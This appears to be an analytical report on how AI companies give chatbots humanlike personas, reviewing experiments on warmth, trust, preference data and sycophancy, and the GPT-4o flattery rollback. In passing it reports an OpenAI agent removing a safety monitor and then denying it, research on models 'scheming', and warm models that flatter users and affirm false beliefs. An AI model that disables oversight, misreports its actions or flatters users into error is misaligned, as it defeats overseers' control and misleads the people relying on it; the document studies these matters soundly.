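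Google's record is mixed too. In 2022 its engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, an early Google language model, was a person. Google rejected the claim and fired him. That year researchers at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, published rules for an experimental chatbot. DeVrio and colleagues summarise the rules as no body, no relationships, no opinions or emotions, and not human. They also collected a post in which Gemini wrote "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how cheese tastes). Elsewhere in the collection it wrote "I'm just a language model!" The user may have been trying to get the reply about pizza, and a single post can't establish how Gemini usually behaves.

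Companion apps offer most of what Jang lists as things to avoid. Luka has advertised Replika as "the AI companion who cares", and the outputs that DeVrio and colleagues collected include a declaration of love and "You can't ignore me forever!" If users pay for a relationship, a company can't easily remove every suggestion of attachment without changing the product.

| Company and product | Kind of name | Personality the company describes | Position on the model's feelings or consciousness |
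|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Technical label | Warm, thoughtful and helpful in 2025; most style rules dropped in 2026 | In 2025, treat consciousness as a complex question, but don't imply feelings or desires |
| Anthropic, Claude | Person's name | Good, wise and virtuous | Uncertain; Claude may be a moral patient |
| Google, Gemini | Constellation | A personal, proactive assistant | DeepMind's 2022 research rules barred claims to emotions |
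| Microsoft, Copilot | Job | AI "for people", not a digital person | Don't suggest emotions, consciousness or social bonds |
| Luka, Replika | Suggests a copy | A companion who cares | Outputs express love and hurt |

### Whether the stated reasons also serve sales

Each position suits the company that holds it. A warm ChatGPT, for example, is pleasant to return to. DeVrio and colleagues mention steering customers towards a purchase as a motive for humanlike design, alongside building trust and engagement. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, told a company publication that natural language, memory and empathy can each be included because they are useful, but together make an AI seem conscious. The article adds that companies that measure success by engagement have a reason to keep adding such traits.

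Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Fortune reported that it has worked hard to present Claude as the safer choice for them, partly through its method of training on written principles. A long document about Claude's good character supports that image. Suggesting that Claude might be conscious also makes the technology sound remarkable, although a cautious bank might prefer a supplier that did not raise the subject. Microsoft has an interest in concluding that models are not conscious, because if models acquired rights, their owners could lose control of very valuable property. Microsoft also competes with the company that Suleyman mainly criticizes.

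None of this proves the stated reasons insincere. What a company gives up for them is a better test. Microsoft's ban on companionship chatbots turned away paying customers whom other suppliers could serve, so it is more persuasive than a design guideline that requires no sacrifice. Interviewing a model before retiring it requires little sacrifice by comparison.

The reasons developers give don't show that commercial deployment needs humanlike design. Jang argues that familiar words make ChatGPT easier to understand, and Anthropic argues that human concepts suit the way Claude was trained. Suleyman thinks the humanlike markers can be removed. These views could all be true even if products without humanlike features sold nearly as well.

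### "Confess", "scheme" and "soul"

The laboratories' research posts can be more dramatic than their advertising. In 2025 OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. OpenAI called the report a "confession" and rewarded it only for honesty. It also worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models, to study "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Anthropic staff nicknamed an early form of Claude's constitution the "soul doc".

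Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object that verbs such as "told" and "lied" imply that a system can communicate and intends to. In their view, this oversells the system and hides the people responsible for it. Brookings, an American think tank, similarly argues that responsibility looks less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

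Researchers who use these words reply that they can be the shortest accurate description of what a model did. Constantin reports, for example, that OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A mechanical description would say that the program ran commands that disabled the monitoring software and, when later asked about this, produced text stating that it had not. That is longer, and most readers will translate it back into "denied". Researchers have also drawn useful ideas from human concepts, including having a model write out intermediate steps. Downes (2026), who writes about educational technology, doubts that anyone is fooled, since people talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather.

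The reply works better for some words than for others. "Denied" requires only a question and a false answer, both of which appear in the log. "Lied" also requires some sign that the model had the correct information when it gave the false answer. "Schemed" requires evidence of a concealed aim, perhaps that the model behaves differently when it detects a monitor. Researchers can look for such evidence, and if they find it, the stronger word is more informative than "denied". "Confession" suggests guilt, while "compliance report" would describe the same thing almost as briefly without that suggestion. "Soul" doesn't describe any behaviour, so accuracy can't be the reason for using it.

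A sentence can use an accurate verb and still leave out the company, as in "The agent denied removing the monitor". "OpenAI's agent denied removing the monitor" is just as short and names the developer, which partly answers the objection from Brookings.

### Classifying and replacing humanlike wording

DeVrio and colleagues classify humanlike expressions in the text that models produce. From 50 sources, most published between 2022 and 2024, they extracted 395 cases, each a user's message with the model's reply. For each reply, at least two researchers marked every phrase that someone might find humanlike, making 3,954 annotations in total. They added sources in batches of ten until no new kinds of expression appeared, and ended with 19 kinds. They class "I understand your interest" as an expression of intelligence, "I felt hurt and angry" as one of vulnerability, and a claim to enjoy the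 scent of incense as one of embodiment.

They also offer five broader lenses for spotting such language, based on whether the text suggests internal states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy or communication skills. One phrase can fit several. For example, "Thank you, friend" suggests a relationship and, if a reader takes it as sincere, a feeling.

The taxonomy's sources were chosen for being humanlike or harmful, so it can't show how common any expression is. "I'm just a language model!" can itself seem humanlike, like the disclaimers that Karami and colleagues counted. Hedges such as "not quite sure" can too, though they may also stop people from relying on a wrong answer. A developer who removed every expression on the list would therefore remove useful warnings along with flattery and declarations of love.

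In a February 2026 paper in *First Monday*, Inie, Zukerman and Bender classify what people write about AI, drawing on scientific texts, news articles and company blogs. They set out eight categories, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. The examples below come from Glessmer's summary and from the newsletter in which Bender and Inie explain the replacements.

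| Category | Common wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | "artificial intelligence" | "probabilistic automation" |
| Products of thinking | "chatbots are good at…" | "chatbots are good for…" |
| Emotion | "ChatGPT struggles to…" | None; avoid it |
| Communication | "answer" | "output" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
| Human role | "tutor" | Describe a tool and its function |
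| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphor | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

The replacement for agency is a clear improvement, because it puts the students back into a sentence about their work. Others are less successful. Bender and Inie suggest "undesirable output" for "hallucination", but a rude reply is also undesirable, and a buyer needs to know that a model invents facts. "False output" would keep that information. "Data is used in setting model weights" doesn't mention who uses the data, although Bender and Inie want to hold people responsible. For "AI agent" they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", chosen partly for its unpleasant acronym, so the term is closer to a protest than a neutral description.

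They acknowledge that some replacements are clumsy and long, but think the extra effort may make people consider what the technology does. Sellers have a reason to resist these replacements, however. Glessmer reports that the *First Monday* paper cites research by Gefen and colleagues that found an AI agent's humanlike appearance predicted acceptance and adoption better than trust did. This doesn't establish that appearing humanlike causes adoption, but a marketing department could easily assume it does.

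A real advertisement shows what the method can do. Microsoft's menu promotes MAI-Code-1.1-Flash with the words "Helps your engineering team write better code faster". It credits "a lightweight, agentic model" built into GitHub Copilot and VS Code, two programming tools. "Helps" makes the model the actor, and "agentic" implies that it acts independently without stating what it does. A version in the style of Bender and Inie might be:

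> Engineering teams can use this small language model, built into GitHub Copilot and VS Code, to write better code faster. It generates code and, depending on the settings, edits files and runs commands.

In the new version, the engineers are responsible for the code, and a buyer learns that the software may change files, which matters for security. It is also longer, at 33 words instead of 20, and loses "agentic", a label customers use to find and compare such products. "Helps" was probably harmless, since people also say a ladder helps them reach a shelf. "Copilot" stays because it is the product's name. "Better code faster" also stays, and although it isn't humanlike, it is the claim a buyer would most need to check.

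## How users respond to humanlike chatbots in experiments and preference data

Researchers have studied whether people like humanlike chatbots by asking them, having them choose between two answers, or giving different people different versions and watching what they do. These methods have produced conflicting results. People say they want chatbots to be more humanlike than they are, but when they compare two answers, they tend to pick the less humanlike one. On one commercial platform, a warm persona increased use, especially for socialising. All these studies concern how a chatbot talks, not how advertisements describe it.

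### What people say they want

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries. The four researchers did the work at Google, which sells Gemini, but their chatbot ran on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant talked with it for four or five minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human or claim to have a body or emotions.

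Almost 68 percent still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 percent rated it at least somewhat conscious. The researchers then asked whether people would prefer a system more or less humanlike than the one they had just used, and 76.2 percent chose "more" or "much more" (80 percent in an earlier version of the paper). A company could easily take this as a reason to add names, jokes and sympathy.

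Participants may not have been asking for those things. When the researchers asked them to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32.1 percent mentioned how well the conversation flowed, 24.4 percent whether it understood their perspective, and 22.5 percent how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth. These percentages are rough, because a Gemini model sorted the answers into categories on which human coders often disagreed. But coding errors are unlikely to explain the wide gap between mentions of conversation flow and mentions of warmth.

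Many of the 76.2 percent may therefore have wanted a chatbot that understood what they meant and kept a conversation going. A developer could improve both abilities without giving the product a name or feelings. The questionnaire may also partly explain the high rating for consciousness, since hardly anyone raised the subject unprompted.

On a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike, answers averaged 3.98 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Some of this gap may arise because people in some countries choose extreme answers on rating scales more readily.

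### Making the same chatbot more humanlike

The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They changed GPT-4o in two ways. To add humanlike design cues, they gave it a name such as Alex, a human emoji instead of a robot, informal wording, and replies that varied in speed and length. To make it more sociable, they had it respond with warmth and empathy, ask follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Each participant used one of four versions, with neither change, only one of them, or both.

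Design cues alone raised the humanlike rating by 0.204 points on the five-point scale, sociability alone by 0.181, and both together by 0.386, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. A seller's choices therefore affect how human a chatbot seems, which counts against the argument that people will anthropomorphise any fluent product to the same degree. But the effect is modest, a little over half the gap between the two groups of countries in the survey. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

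Participants also wrote longer messages to the most humanlike version. The paper's text calls this measure the number of messages, but it is almost certainly message length, which is what the cited figure plots. The researchers calculated both measures but adjusted only length for differences between languages, which matches the standardised scores in the figure. The text also explains the result by noting that both people and the chatbot wrote more.

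The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation, which is fairly small, and its commercial value is uncertain. A chatbot that asks how someone's dinner turned out will get a longer reply than one that lists ingredients, but the person may not come back the next day or pay for a subscription. The conversations lasted at most five minutes, too short to show whether anyone would have stayed longer by choice.

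Brazilian and Japanese participants reacted in opposite ways. Brazilians who used more humanlike versions wrote more, reported more trust, and were more inclined to use the system again and to think it would make a good friend. In Japan, the version with design cues but no added sociability lowered participants' trust, their willingness to use it again, and their sense that it could be a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

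These national results are much less reliable than the overall ones. Each version had only about 100 participants per country. The paper charts six outcomes for three versions in six countries, or 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect. The researchers describe the country findings as exploratory. They wrote an analysis plan in advance but, because of an upload problem, did not formally register it. This result is too weak for a company to plan its Japanese product around, but it is a good reason to test that product in Japan before copying the Brazilian version.

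All four versions also came from the same sociable model, so the experiment compared an ordinary chatbot with a friendlier one. It is a poor guide to how people would react to a product with no persona.

### Trust and the fear of betrayal

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured behavioural trust, or trust shown through actions, by having participants play a game for money. Each participant started with 100 points, worth 2.5 US cents each, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. In the example participants read, a person sends 40 points and keeps 60. The chatbot receives 120 and returns 60, so the person finishes with 120 points, or $3.00. Participants should send a lot if they expect a generous return and nothing if they expect the chatbot to keep everything.

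The amounts participants sent to the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either.

This is evidence against Public Citizen's claim that humanlike cues build trust, which is one step in its account of the business motive. Here the cues produced longer messages but not more trust. But sending a chatbot points worth at most $2.50 is not much like following its advice about a medicine, and a chat about food gives people little basis for deciding whether to trust it. The researchers warn that the result may not extend to medical, financial or emotional matters.

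Humanlike design could also reduce trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes a theory from researchers at the business school INSEAD about how an AI system's apparent agency, or capacity to plan and act, affects trust. More apparent agency can make a system look more capable, which encourages trust. But people also suffer from betrayal aversion, a dislike of being let down by someone who could have chosen otherwise, beyond the loss itself. For example, losing change to a dishonest shopkeeper feels worse than losing the same amount to a faulty vending machine. If an AI system seems to have more agency, people may expect its failures to hurt more and so hesitate to rely on it.

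The theory also predicts that people will judge whether the designer is trustworthy when a system seems to have little agency, and whether the system itself is trustworthy when it seems to have a lot. A firm with an excellent reputation might therefore do better to sell "our invoice software" than "Nora", while an unknown firm might prefer the humanlike name so that customers judge the product rather than the firm.

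This is a theoretical model, but experiments support the idea that people react differently to betrayal by a person. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, used a similar trust game in which the other player was either a human or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as humans. Participants trusted the human less, even after the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to unknown odds. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, also concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of people as averse to algorithms.

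Delle Foglie and colleagues compared a machine with a person, not with a more humanlike machine, so none of this establishes that a friendlier chatbot arouses fear of betrayal. In the ten-country project, the humanlike versions did not seem more competent or intelligent, so a gain in apparent ability probably didn't offset a greater fear of betrayal. A simpler explanation is that participants noticed the chatbot's manner but didn't think it affected how many points they would get back.

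### Which answers people choose

People's choices between answers tell a different story from their stated wishes. *HumT DumT*, by three researchers at Stanford, scores the tone of a text by asking who would be likely to say it. For a text *s*, the formula is:

> HumT(*s*) = log [ (P("He said *s*") + P("She said *s*")) / P("It said *s*") ]

P is the probability that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives to each sentence. For the text "Hello!", the researchers add the probabilities of "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" and divide by the probability of "It said Hello!" The score is the logarithm of this ratio. People say hello far more often than things do, so the ratio is above 1 and the score is positive. A ratio of 3 would give a score of about 1.1. A line of computer code is more probable after "It said", so its score is negative. To reduce noise, the researchers average 100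 calculations and use only the first 300 characters of each text.

The score measures whether a text sounds like a particular individual or like an impersonal source. It correlates strongly with social closeness and more weakly with warmth. Four students who knew the project rated 600 texts each, and their judgements broadly agreed with the scores. The score isn't based on content, so a true answer and a false one can receive the same score.

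The researchers applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preference data. An AI system made the judgements in one collection, UltraFeedback, but others recorded choices by thousands of people. Preferred answers were less humanlike on average. The gap was widest in PRISM, a collection from 1,500 people in 75 countries, where preferred answers averaged 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two numbers, but only this order fits its conclusion.) Converted from logarithms back into ratios, the averages are about 1.04 and 1.08, so the preferred answers were about 4 percent less humanlike.

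That tendency is slight, and with so many examples even a slight tendency will be statistically significant, but it was widespread. In a separate collection of conversations, it held for topics from coding to life advice, though the result for mathematics was unclear. It reversed only for greetings, where preferred replies were about 3 percent more humanlike, a difference that could easily be chance. The tendency did not differ significantly by gender, age, race or familiarity with language models.

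A more serious problem is that the humanlike answers were often worse in other ways. When asked how to make a piece of code run asynchronously, an early Llama model replied "No problem, I can help you with that!", while an early Claude model began listing methods. When asked its age, a model called Dolly wrote "i am 30 years old", while the preferred answer explained that it was an AI. The first humanlike reply is useless and the second is false, so people could reject both without disliking a friendly tone. Most of the models in these examples date from 2023 or earlier, and current chatbots rarely answer a coding question with only a pleasantry. The 400,000 examples may be better evidence about weak models that padded their answers than about how people respond to Claude or ChatGPT now.

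A fairer test would hold the quality of the answers constant. The researchers came closer to this with DumT, their method for making a model less humanlike. They took 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred one was less humanlike, and trained a small Llama 3 model to produce answers more like the preferred ones and less like the others. The trained model scored higher overall than the original on a standard benchmark (0.70 against 0.65), but far worse on some easy conversational prompts, where chattier answers score higher.

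In a study with 492 Americans, the plainer model won 40 percent of comparisons and the original 36 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants called the original "friendly" and "engaging", and others found it "too friendly" or wordy. One objected to an AI implying that it was sorry when it cannot feel anything. If a humanlike tone were essential to a chatbot's appeal, the plainer model should have lost clearly, so the result is evidence against the argument from competition, although choosing one answer in a paid study is a much smaller decision than choosing a product.

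How a developer removes the humanlike tone also matters. A model that was only instructed to be less humanlike gave awkward, robotic answers, which participants disliked. A small firm that builds on another company's model can often only use instructions, so it may find a plain manner harder to achieve than the company that trained the model.

### Where the friendly tone comes from

Chatbot answers scored as more humanlike than web text of the kind base models learn from. The researchers take this as a sign that the humanlike tone comes from post-training. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because web pages usually aren't replies to anyone, and people's replies to the same questions scored even higher than the chatbots' answers. But it is consistent with the earlier finding that post-training made first-person phrases much more common in a small model.

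If people prefer plainer answers, though, their preferences can't easily explain why post-training makes models friendlier. The researchers also trained a copy of the Llama model on 500 preference pairs chosen at random, without regard to tone, and it too became less humanlike. Pleasantries may instead come from the sample answers and instructions that developers supply. In that case, "Happy to help!" reflects a company's guess about what customers want more than customers' actual choices. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one small model, and companies have much newer preference data that might show the opposite.

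### Why stated wishes and choices can disagree

Someone can want a more humanlike chatbot and still reject the more humanlike of two answers. The survey participants seem to have associated human likeness with being understood, while HumT measures personal tone. A chatbot could therefore become much better at understanding what people mean while its HumT score stayed the same or fell.

The survey question also didn't mention any drawbacks of a more humanlike system. When people compare two real answers, they can see that an opening sentence of sympathy delays the information, and they can see exactly what it adds. They may sincerely want a more humanlike system and still dislike that opening.

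The tasks also differed. The survey followed a few minutes of small talk, where a personal manner is fitting, while the preference data includes many requests for code, facts and political arguments. The exception for greetings fits this explanation, though that exception is uncertain. A study could separate these possibilities by asking the same people what they want and then having them choose between two versions of the same answer that differ only in tone, during both small talk and practical work. It would also need to run for more than one session, because a remark that wastes time in a single answer might make later conversations more pleasant.

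### Whether people come back

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured return visits to Agnes AI, a commercial platform based in Singapore that answers questions and produces images, videos, slides and reports through a chat window. In December 2025 the platform randomly assigned 9,586 new users to one of two personas for 18 days. One was warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other was concise, neutral and focused on the task. Both used the same model, which has about 8 billion parameters, and differed only in their standing instructions. One of the five researchers works for the company behind Agnes.

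The warm persona increased the number of sessions by 8.1 percent, time spent by 10.6 percent, exchanges by 24.2 percent and files produced by 12.3 percent. The researchers counted a new session after 30 minutes without a message. The effects depended on what people came for, which the researchers judged from each session's first message.

| Purpose of the opening message | Exchanges in the first session | Files in the first session | Number of later sessions |
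|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | No significant change | No significant change | +12.2% |
| Socialising | +16.0% | No significant change | +49.4% |
| Seeking knowledge | +15.9% | +18.7% | No significant change |

People who opened with a task behaved much the same in their first session regardless of the chatbot's persona. This suggests that warmth matters least when people know what they want done, as with invoice software. But later sessions that opened with a task became more frequent, so warmth may bring people back with more work.

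The researchers also used entropy to measure how varied a conversation was. Entropy is 0 when every message has the same purpose and 1 when tasks, socialising and questions each make up a third. Among people who began by socialising, entropy rose by 9.2 percent in the first session, but they didn't produce significantly more files. People who came for knowledge tended to stay on the subject and produced more files.

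The plain persona had about 7 percent fewer sessions and a fifth fewer exchanges than the warm one. A company might well regret that loss, but people would still use its product, so this looks much more like competitive need than commercial need. The loss could grow with time, since the warm persona's advantage in sessions was 3.4 percent in the first six days and 30.4 percent in the last six. But users averaged only 1.7 sessions over the whole period, so the later percentages are based on few visits, and the advantage in time spent shrank from 9.3 to 2.6 percent.

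The 49.4 percent rise in social sessions also started from a low base. The share of users who came back to socialise at least once rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Agnes may not be typical of general chatbots, because more than a third of users with an identifiable purpose opened by socialising.

More use doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Every exchange uses computing power, so if users paid a flat fee, a persona that increased conversation by a quarter without increasing renewals would reduce profit. The experiment did not measure purchases or subscriptions. The warm persona also combined several changes, including a different strategy for interacting with users, so the extra exchanges may have come from the way it invited replies rather than from its warmth.

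*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coached people to be more physically active, also found mixed results. The empathetic chatbot tended to do better on participants' step counts and inspired more trust, but the version without empathy remained competitive in the weekly ratings. One would expect empathy to help with coaching, which depends on motivation.

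### What warmth does to accuracy

A warm manner can make a chatbot's answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026; first results released in 2025). They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

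The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates between 4 and 35 percent. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract is larger than the average on any of the four tests, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

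The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) gives an example about Hitler's supposed escape to Argentina. The original model replied that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that many people believed he had escaped.

Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on direct, unemotional versions of the same replies. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' answers were shorter, but length explained little of the difference. Apart from one small model, the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those tests would probably miss the problem.

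The result doesn't show that every friendly chatbot is unreliable. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be. The researchers tested models from 2024 and acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training. They also think it might be possible to reward warmth and accuracy together. Still, people often soften bad news to keep a conversation pleasant, and a model trained on human text could easily learn to do the same.

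For a seller, these errors are a drawback of giving a product a persona. The earlier example of two competing firms left them out by assuming that a persona doesn't affect the quality of the product. If warmth makes an invoice tool accept a wrong total because the user seems sure of it, the customer will eventually find the mistake in the accounts. Someone who asks a general chatbot about history may never find out about an error, and may enjoy being agreed with. Sellers are therefore more likely to limit humanlike design for the sake of accuracy when buyers can check the output.

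### Sales, and telling customers that a seller is a bot

Few experiments have measured purchases while varying how humanlike a chatbot is. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes large trials at an online retailer. In one, 44,000 shoppers asked for help before buying, and the retailer assigned two-thirds of them to a chatbot. The trials varied whether the retailer used generative AI, but not how human the AI seemed.

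*Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2021) reports an experiment with an American clothing retailer whose chatbot bought used clothes. Customers described a garment and received a cash offer, which they could accept. The experiment randomly varied the chatbot's humanlike features, which increased completed transactions but also made customers more sensitive to the size of the offer. Chatbots of that period followed narrow scripts, so the humanlike features may have compensated for limits that language models don't have.

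Other field experiments tested how customers respond when they learn they are dealing with a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not reveal they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

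Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a smaller loss among 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing the chatbot's identity reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11 percent, while humanlike features such as interjections increased it. The drivers were being offered work, so they probably had a stronger reason to respond than people who receive unexpected sales calls.

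In the sales calls, an undisclosed machine did as well as a good salesperson, and the purchases disappeared when customers learned what it was. The customers were either reacting to being told it was a machine or using that as an excuse to end an unwelcome call, so these losses don't show that AI products must seem human in order to sell. People who open ChatGPT already know that it is a machine and have chosen to use it, so its developer has no such loss to avoid. The freight experiment is more relevant to a company that phones people who didn't ask for a call, because a humanlike voice might win back some of the responses it loses by disclosing that the caller is a machine.

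## Evidence from products on the market

Experiments rarely track whether customers buy a product. But companies keep changing how humanlike their products are, and customers respond by coming back, paying, complaining or leaving. Each change is a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher arranged. Companies seldom change one thing at a time, so the effect of humanlikeness is hard to isolate.

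### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a large base model, in 2020. Programmers connected their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and paid by the length of the text. To get a summary, they often had to write the start of a document in which a summary would naturally come next.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022, on a free web page. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes it as a slapdash demonstration that became the fastest-growing consumer product in history. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three years after its release, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

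Unlike GPT-3, ChatGPT was free and had a chat window and a persona. It was also much better at doing what people asked. Two products from the years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT help separate these changes. The companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology in 2020. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, became the default model in OpenAI's API in January 2022.

| Product | Chat window | Free to the public | Trained to follow instructions | Persona |
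|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 through the API, 2020 | No | No | No | None |
| Replika, 2020 | Yes | Partly | No | Strong |
| InstructGPT through the API, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Slight |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |

Replika had a chat window and a much stronger persona than ChatGPT. Its use boomed during the pandemic, and many users fell in love with their companions, but it stayed far smaller than ChatGPT. Evidently, a persona in a chat window wasn't enough to create mass demand if the software couldn't also help with an essay or a spreadsheet. InstructGPT could help with both, but its release through the API didn't attract a rush of users as ChatGPT did, probably because most people had no practical way to use an API.

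The jump most likely happened because a free chat page let people who can't program use a model that followed instructions. The persona probably contributed less. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's tone team spent years making ChatGPT sound less like a "prudent robot" and more like a warm friend, so it was still rather stiff when it first attracted a huge audience.

But even the stiff version used "I" and apologised. The evidence lacks a comparison with a free page that uses the same model but writes its answers like a reference book. User numbers are also a poor measure of sales when the product is free.

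### The version that won the test

At first OpenAI hardly measured whether people came back. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues objected when the company began tracking hourly, daily and monthly use in early 2023. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success.

That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and that those given it were more likely to return each day.

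Before a release, OpenAI's tone team also tries each model by hand, which the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version, GG, the next day.

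Three OpenAI employees said that the tone team had opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them). But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers thought the model felt slightly off. In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts.

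The HH test is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot's manner affects return visits, but it compared whole models, and OpenAI lists better use of memory and fresher data among the update's other changes. A chatbot that remembers a user's half-finished project gives that user a practical reason to come back, whatever its tone. Neither account gives the size of HH's advantage, so it could have been large or barely detectable.

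The test was also a poor guide to what happened next. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users may enjoy praise for a few days and then find it irritating, or worthless once they notice that every idea gets it. The people who complained online may also have differed from the average user in the test. OpenAI withdrew HH too quickly for anyone to learn whether its advantage would have lasted.

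The rollback also didn't restore a neutral version for comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, but the company kept it to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Flattery and human likeness

HH is easy to cite as proof that humanlike chatbots keep customers, but a reply can flatter without sounding human, and sound human without flattering. Here are four possible replies to the cereal cafe:

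| | Doesn't flatter | Flatters |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "Demand is likely to be low." | "Exceptional concept. Strong potential." |
| **Humanlike** | "Honestly, I'd drop this one. I can't picture anyone paying for it." | "I love this! You have such a gift for ideas." |

HH differed from its rivals in flattery, eagerness to chat, memory and probably many other ways. Users may have come back because it seemed like a friend, or only because it flattered them. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have had to give each kind of reply to a different group of users and compare how many came back.

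Flattery is the more likely explanation, given the training method. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its engineers concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges people liked. Someone who has just shared a business plan may well give a thumbs-up for praise. That would also reconcile HH with the Stanford comparison of preferred and rejected answers, in which people slightly preferred the less humanlike answers, since people could be indifferent to a personal tone and still enjoy praise.

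When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Developers may therefore find it hard in practice to separate friendliness from this kind of agreement, and a company that wants only the friendliness may have to train the model not to agree with false beliefs.

### The colder GPT-5 and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less than its predecessor and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI had a strong reason to make that change, because there had been reports of users in mental-health crises, some of which led to lawsuits. Some customers found the new model cold. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, quotes one who had called GPT-4o "mom" and another who had lost an "only friend overnight". After many requests from paying customers, OpenAI restored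 GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Customers may have objected to the change itself as well as to the coldness. Cheong and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found casual users were indifferent to changes in a chatbot's tone or voice, while the heaviest 1 percent wanted its voice and personality to stay the same. People who want consistency would object to any replacement, including a warmer one. According to OpenAI (2026), the customers who asked for GPT-4o preferred its warmth but also wanted more time to move certain work, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model.

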